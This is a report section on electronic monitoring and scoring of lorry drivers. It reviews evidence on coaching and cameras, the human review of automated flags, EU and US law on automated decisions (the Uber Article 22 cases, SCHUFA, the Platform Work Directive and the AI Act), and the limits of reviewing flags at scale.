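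The drivers in the control groups were monitored too, so a difference between them and the pilot groups would point to the coaching and rewards, not to the recording device. For the same reason, the trial cannot show what monitoring alone achieves. It also counted harsh events instead of crashes, and a driver who wants a reward for smooth driving may sometimes brake too gently.

Boodlal and Chiang consider driver behaviour by far the largest single contributor to better fuel efficiency, and put the difference between a good driver and a poor one at up to 35%. In the Dutch fleet data, the truck seemed to matter more. Both findings can be right, because coaching can improve every driver's fuel use even if most of the gap between two particular drivers comes from their engines. Evidence that coaching works is therefore not necessarily a good basis for ranking drivers.

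The estimated benefits of in-cab cameras are larger but less certain. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, estimated in 2017 that video monitoring on every large truck in the country could prevent 63,243 crashes and 293 deaths a year. Research sponsored by a camera supplier estimated that cameras could prevent 801 deaths a year if truck and bus firms combined them with training. Both estimates project what might happen if every firm used the technology well, and the ELD mandate shows that projected benefits may not appear.

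In *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 managers and followed up with drivers. They found that the technology seemed to help when managers used it to give clear, constructive feedback. It did harm when constant alerts made drivers numb to warnings, or when drivers relied on automation so much that they paid less attention. Drivers also resisted systems they thought did not fit real driving conditions.

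Rajiv Sabherwal, one of the researchers, says that video moves safety conversations "from debate to diagnosis" because drivers can see the moment for themselves. This helps when the dispute is about what happened, such as whether a driver was using a phone. But some disputes are about why something happened, and truckers complain that dispatchers cut these short by quoting data at them. If a driver was late because of a planner, for example, the manager needs to look beyond the video.

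The managers described what they believed worked, but the study did not compare crash rates at firms that coached well and badly. Managers who get on with their drivers may also coach more, which would make coaching look more effective than it is. Still, their account fits the results of the American trial.

### Performance and stress in other jobs

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples totalling 23,461 people, mostly outside transport. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but they did find that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when their employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

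Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found much the same result in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of about 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. The correlation with stress is small, accounting for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. For most workers, then, monitoring is a minor source of stress, though an average can hide a few who suffer badly from it.

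These averages do not contradict the coaching trial, which added feedback and rewards and measured the same behaviours it coached. In the ELD results, too, hours compliance improved greatly but overall safety did not. Monitoring seems better at changing what it records than at improving drivers' work overall. A firm that wants fewer late breaks may well get them, but it should check separately whether its drivers are safer.

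### How far the comparison holds for lorry drivers

In each of these workplaces, the system recorded that something had stopped, slowed or gone missing, but often not why. This supports the first premise of the case against driver profiles, that logs omit causes. The Chinese and Indian studies also support the third and fourth premises, because people blamed workers for recorded delays and penalties followed. These interviews offer little support for the second premise, that some workers keep getting worse conditions than others.

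Road haulage differs from food delivery most in the danger it poses to other people. The National Academies estimate that crashes involving articulated lorries and similar trucks kill roughly 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year. The public therefore has a much stronger claim to know how long a trucker has been driving than a customer has to know where a courier is. A government that stopped recording driving hours would lose its main way of enforcing limits on them, whereas a delivery platform would lose little by hiding a courier's location from customers.

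The law also makes the record harder to manipulate. A courier can change the track on the map by choosing another street, but a lorry driver can't drive for an hour without the tachograph recording it. Drivers have more freedom in how they label the time when the lorry is standing still, so a manager can rely on the driving rows of a log more than on the rows for breaks and rests. The Granada system uses the break and rest rows to tell types of driver apart.

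Many lorry drivers also know their manager, while a platform courier may have only an app and a chat window. A manager who knows the driver can hear about the fog or the queue before deciding anything. Deliveroo's riders had no comparable way to explain most absences. But even in Amazon's warehouses, which have managers on site, the tracked labour differed from the actual labour. At a carrier with 1,000 drivers and one safety manager, a driver may be about as anonymous as a courier.

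It also matters when people see the data. Meng and colleagues argue that a live map gives customers waiting for a meal little time to reflect, because each pause seems to call for an immediate judgement. A dispatcher watching a stationary truck on a screen, with a customer on the phone, is in much the same position. A safety manager who reads last week's infractions on a Monday can check the delivery notes and ring the driver first.

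## Human review, explanation and limits on using the data

In a human review, someone with the information and the authority to change the outcome examines the case. A manager who checks the delivery notes and phones the driver has begun one. Some firms also use the term for much less, such as a click that confirms what the software proposed. European courts and regulators have had to decide whether such a click counts, mostly in disputes over ride-hailing drivers who lost their accounts.

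### What a reviewer needs

The infraction that the Granada software recorded for driver39, who drove for 16 minutes beyond nine hours, shows what a proper review would require.

| What the reviewer needs | What it would add in driver39's case |
|---|---|
| The raw record | The day was a Tuesday, so the driver had probably not used up the week's two ten-hour days |
| The driver's account | Whether the 33-minute "break" was really unloading, and why the lorry moved for one minute at 21:59 |
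| The route and schedule | When the plan had the driver finishing, and who made the plan |
| A fair baseline | How often other drivers on the same run go past nine hours |
| Power to change the result | The reviewer could remove the infraction and restore any points or work the driver had lost |

A manager who sees only "excessive driving" has no reason to doubt the flag, but with the raw record could find out in a few minutes that the driver may have broken no rule. The review could also find against driver39 if the "break" was actually unloading.

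A manager who reviews a flag needs to be able to change everything that followed from it. If the manager deletes an infraction from the list but the monthly score stays the same, the driver still loses the bonus. The manager also needs to be free to disagree with the software, and a manager whose own bonus depends on closing cases quickly has a reason to accept its flags.

Keeping an exhausted driver off the road can't wait for a review, but warnings, lost bonuses and changes of route nearly always can.

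### Approving every flag in seconds

Suppose a safety manager opens 120 flags and approves them all in 20 minutes, or ten seconds each. For each flag, the screen shows a name, a rule and a button. The manager has 15 years' experience and is allowed to reject any flag.

A manager who approves a recorded breach in ten seconds is not necessarily being careless. Software is usually good at adding up minutes, and a manager who knows the fleet may recognise many of the cases. But ten seconds is too short to open a delivery note or ring the driver, so the manager can confirm only that the breach appears in the record. That may be enough for a compliance file, but the approval should not cost the driver a bonus, because the manager hasn't found out whether the driver could have avoided the breach.

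The lack of rejections is also informative. If 5% of the flags were wrong and the manager caught every error, the chance of finding none in 120 would be

0.95<sup>120</sup> ≈ 0.002

Either the software makes far fewer mistakes than that, or the manager is missing them. The firm can check by mixing in flags it knows to be wrong, such as late breaks that a customer's gate log has explained. If the manager approves all 20 of 20 such flags, the other approvals are little evidence that those flags were right. A high rejection rate would not prove that the reviews are good, though, because a manager could be rejecting flags against favourite drivers.

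### Article 22 and Uber's reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from making a decision about a person solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

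Because of the word "solely", companies can argue that the rule doesn't apply when a human makes the final decision. Uber made this argument before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three linked cases about Uber and its competitor Ola on 4 April 2023. One case concerned four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to look at other facts as well.

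WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the court wanted evidence that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases on the basis of those conversations, but had no examples or figures. For three of the four drivers, the court found the decisions fully automated and in breach of Article 22. The lower court had accepted the human checks, but this court found they were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the judgment as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers.

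The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court. An interview is good evidence that somebody listened, but the interviewer might still lack the trip records or the power to overrule the software. A firm could therefore satisfy this court without meeting all five requirements in the table.

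European guidelines on Article 22 come closer to those requirements. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the three judgments, explains that they require the human to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. The manager with 120 flags has both, but without evidence of any real examination, a court could well regard those approvals as symbolic too.

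In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French privacy regulator that cooperated on the case, says that Uber blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human intervention. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the events to between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended some drivers after classifying their routes as unnecessary detours taken to raise the fare. A detour around a closed road can produce the same track on a map, so the driver's account matters.

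Uber disputes the decision. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that the company has appealed, so the fine may change.

### When the score counts as the decision

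Calculating a driver's score may count as an automated decision even if a manager decides what to do with it. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay, and lenders decided whether to give them a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

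No ruling cited here applies this to lorry drivers, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Take the firm that starts every driver on 100 points, deducts five for each infraction and reserves its best-paid routes for drivers with at least 90. For a driver on 85 points, the law would probably work like this:

| What happens to the driver | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software withholds the best-paid routes and nobody looks at the case | Probably, if the driver loses substantial pay |
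| A manager approves the software's list at ten seconds a name | Probably, because the approval is symbolic |
| A manager reads the records, hears the driver and decides | Not to the manager's decision, but possibly to the score if the manager relied on it heavily |
| An app suggests a short lesson on planning breaks | Probably not, because the effect is small |

SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies. A fleet-software supplier usually processes data on the haulage firm's behalf, in which case the haulage firm is responsible for the score.

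Whether losing good work is serious enough for Article 22 to apply is likely to remain disputed. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a collective claim, brought in 2026, that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. If the claim succeeds, haulage firms that let software allocate routes will have reason to worry that they are in breach too.

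### What an explanation must contain

Drivers can't contest a decision they don't understand. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Drivers asked Uber and Ola how they matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores, and the Amsterdam court granted most of their requests. It held that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and, in general terms, the weight of each. Metikoš adds that the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

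Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could give partial information to protect their secrets, but had no grounds to withhold everything. The order did not immediately produce an explanation. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay that amount for failing to comply in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day.

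In February 2025 the EU's highest court set a standard for explaining automated decisions across the Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach that particular result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

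For the driver on 85 points, such an explanation might read: "You lost 15 points for late breaks on 3, 10 and 17 March. With two late breaks instead of three, you would have kept your route." The driver can then reply that the same warehouse caused all three late breaks. The software didn't have that information, but the dates in its explanation let the driver supply it. If the explanation said only that "several behavioural factors" had lowered the score, the driver wouldn't know which days to explain.

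Metikoš identifies a serious gap in the right to an explanation, which the Amsterdam court limited to fully automated decisions, although the Austrian regulator had granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a firm that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain the algorithm, even if the decision rests mostly on the algorithm's output. The SCHUFA judgment closes part of this gap, because a score that others rely on heavily can itself count as the automated decision. In any case, drivers can use the GDPR's general right of access to get a copy of their data, including the log and the score.

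### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. Its rules on explanation and review also cover decisions that software only supports, so a platform can't avoid them by having a person make the final decision. The rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

The directive limits what platforms may do with data:

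- They may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations.
- They may not collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work.
- They may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer characteristics such as religion, ethnic origin or health.

Platforms must also tell workers what their systems monitor and how they assess performance. At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The people who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to overrule them. The platform may not punish these people for overruling a system, so managers have less reason to approve flags just to stay out of trouble.

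Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a precise reply within two weeks, and if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Errors appear to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

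Most lorry drivers fall outside the EU Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise individuals' paid work at customers' request through a website or app and use automated systems to do so. A courier app clearly qualifies. Mondaq's law-firm commentary *The EU Platform Work Directive* calls the definition "intentionally broad", so an app that matches self-employed drivers with loads might qualify too. A haulage firm whose planner sends employed drivers out in the firm's own lorries would normally not qualify, even if it used the same scoring software as the courier app.

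Even platform workers may have to wait for these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

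Some of the other states are close to passing their laws. The Czech Republic has published a draft whose main provisions should apply from January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had published no draft by late September and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Until a state passes its law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

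### Rules for ordinary employees

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, matters more for employed drivers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor or evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits. Employers who use such systems must tell workers beforehand and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Workers can ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on the system's output, even if a human made the decision.

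The act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. A firm should confirm the current date before relying on the delay. It should also check whether its software counts as AI under the act. The Granada system, which learns groups of drivers from data, very probably does, while a spreadsheet that deducts five points for each infraction probably doesn't, even though it can harm a driver just as much.

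Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive together still do not cover some of the software used in conventional jobs. They point out that a system can comply with privacy law and still impose unreasonable targets. They want the Quality Jobs Act, a law that the Commission hoped to propose in early December 2026, to guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. This would suit haulage well, because the employer is the one who knows the routes and can ask the driver.

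The United States has no general federal law that requires human review of automated decisions about workers. The federal rule against using ELD data to harass drivers covers only pressure to break the hours rules or to drive while ill or tired. According to *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026), state laws on recording, biometric data and notice vary so much that carriers must tailor their monitoring policies to each state. These laws mostly concern how a firm collects data, so a firm that has every driver's consent to be filmed may still misjudge the footage.

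California's rules are stricter. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027, cover larger businesses that use software to replace human judgement in decisions such as assigning work, setting pay or dismissing staff. A firm avoids the rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager who spent ten seconds on each flag would probably fail this test, since the screen showed no other information to consider. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that would have barred California employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

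### Limits set by contracts and regulators

Unions can negotiate limits that the law doesn't provide. The national contract between the Teamsters union and UPS, the American parcel company, bars UPS from dismissing a driver solely because of satellite tracking data, unless the driver was dishonest and meant to defraud the company. To dismiss a driver for any other offence, UPS must confirm the offence by direct observation or other evidence.

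An arbitrator can apply this simple rule without understanding the software, but it protects drivers against dismissal more than against a worse route or a low score. It also requires confirmation that something happened, which may not reveal why. A supervisor who watches a van stand still for 40 minutes has confirmed the tracking data but may not know that the driver was waiting for a customer to find a key.

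British regulators expect haulage firms to check drivers' records, raise infringements with the drivers and act if they recur. Firms commonly print an infringement report, go through it with the driver and have the driver sign it. The signature proves the conversation took place, but the driver may have signed without agreeing. The form would be much more useful with spaces for the driver's explanation and for what the firm will change. If five drivers write "queue at gate" about the same customer, the planner can look into delays at that site.

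Aloisi and De Stefano think workers should negotiate over such systems before a firm introduces them, because workers who are told shortly before installation have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms is a small sample, but drivers know things a software supplier may not, such as which warehouses are slow.

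### Automated responses to camera data

Some fleet products launched in 2026 need less human involvement, although European law demands more. In June the camera company Netradyne announced a platform whose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, follow up on what the cameras detect. *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the platform starts and completes this follow-up automatically. One agent sends drivers recognition for good driving, and another produces performance figures and written summaries for company leaders. Netradyne describes the change as a move to systems that "actively drive what should happen next".

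In October, Isaac, another supplier, introduced in-cab safety warnings that fleets can configure. The warnings are meant to reduce the number of videos managers have to review (Roberto, 2026, *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI*).

Warnings in the cab don't need human review. If a camera mistakes a glance at a mirror for distraction, the driver hears an unnecessary beep and carries on. It becomes a problem if the same event also enters a score that affects pay, because the firm has then saved the manager's time by removing the check. Automatic praise is also mostly harmless unless the firm links it to a bonus. Drivers on quiet motorways may then get more praise and more money than colleagues in the city.

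Written summaries for company leaders are a greater risk. An executive who reads that a driver "continues to struggle with following distance" may never learn that other cars kept cutting in. The agent could write that sentence from accurate data before anyone in the office has watched any of the clips.

The same kind of agent could also improve reviews. For driver39, it could count the long days since Monday, find the job sheet, request the customer's gate log and ask the driver what happened at 21:59. Collecting this might take a manager half an hour. If the agent left the conclusion blank, the manager could weigh the evidence before reaching one. None of the launch reports describes an agent used this way.

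### Can managers review everything?

The practical objection to human review is that managers don't have time for it. If a manager has 60 drivers who each get four flags a week, reviewing all 240 flags at ten minutes each would take 40 hours, a full working week. A law that required managers to review every flag would probably lead more of them to approve each one in ten seconds.

But most flags don't need a review if they have no consequences for the driver. Suppose the firm proposes a consequence, such as a warning or a lost bonus, in only 12 of the 240 cases. At 20 minutes each, those reviews take four hours. The manager could spend another two hours on 12 of the other flags, chosen at random, to learn how often the software is wrong. Software can select the 12 serious cases without judging them.

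This works only if the unreviewed flags have no effect. If each one still deducts five points and the points decide next month's routes, most of the 240 cases affect drivers' routes without a manager's review. The firm would have to deduct points only after someone had confirmed the flag, or stop using the score to allocate routes.

Choosing which flags to review can also be unfair. City and motorway drivers might have the same number of flags and be at fault equally often. If the software sends the manager every flag from city drivers, because their scores are lower, but only a tenth of those from motorway drivers, the files will contain ten times as many confirmed faults for city drivers. Selecting flags by the seriousness of the event or of the proposed consequence avoids some of this, because it doesn't use the driver's past score.

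Drivers are better than any software at identifying wrong flags, so they could select cases for review by disputing flags in an app, ideally with a few words about the cause. But confident drivers will dispute more often than new recruits or those who struggle with the language, so the random checks would still be necessary. Software can also group flags by place. If 15 late breaks in a month follow deliveries to the same warehouse, the manager can treat them as one problem and start by ringing the warehouse.

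At a firm like Jordan Carriers, with 1,000 drivers and one safety manager, even selective review may not be feasible. At the same rates, the manager would face 4,000 flags a week and 200 proposed consequences, which would take about 67 hours to review. The firm would have to hire another reviewer or attach consequences to fewer flags.
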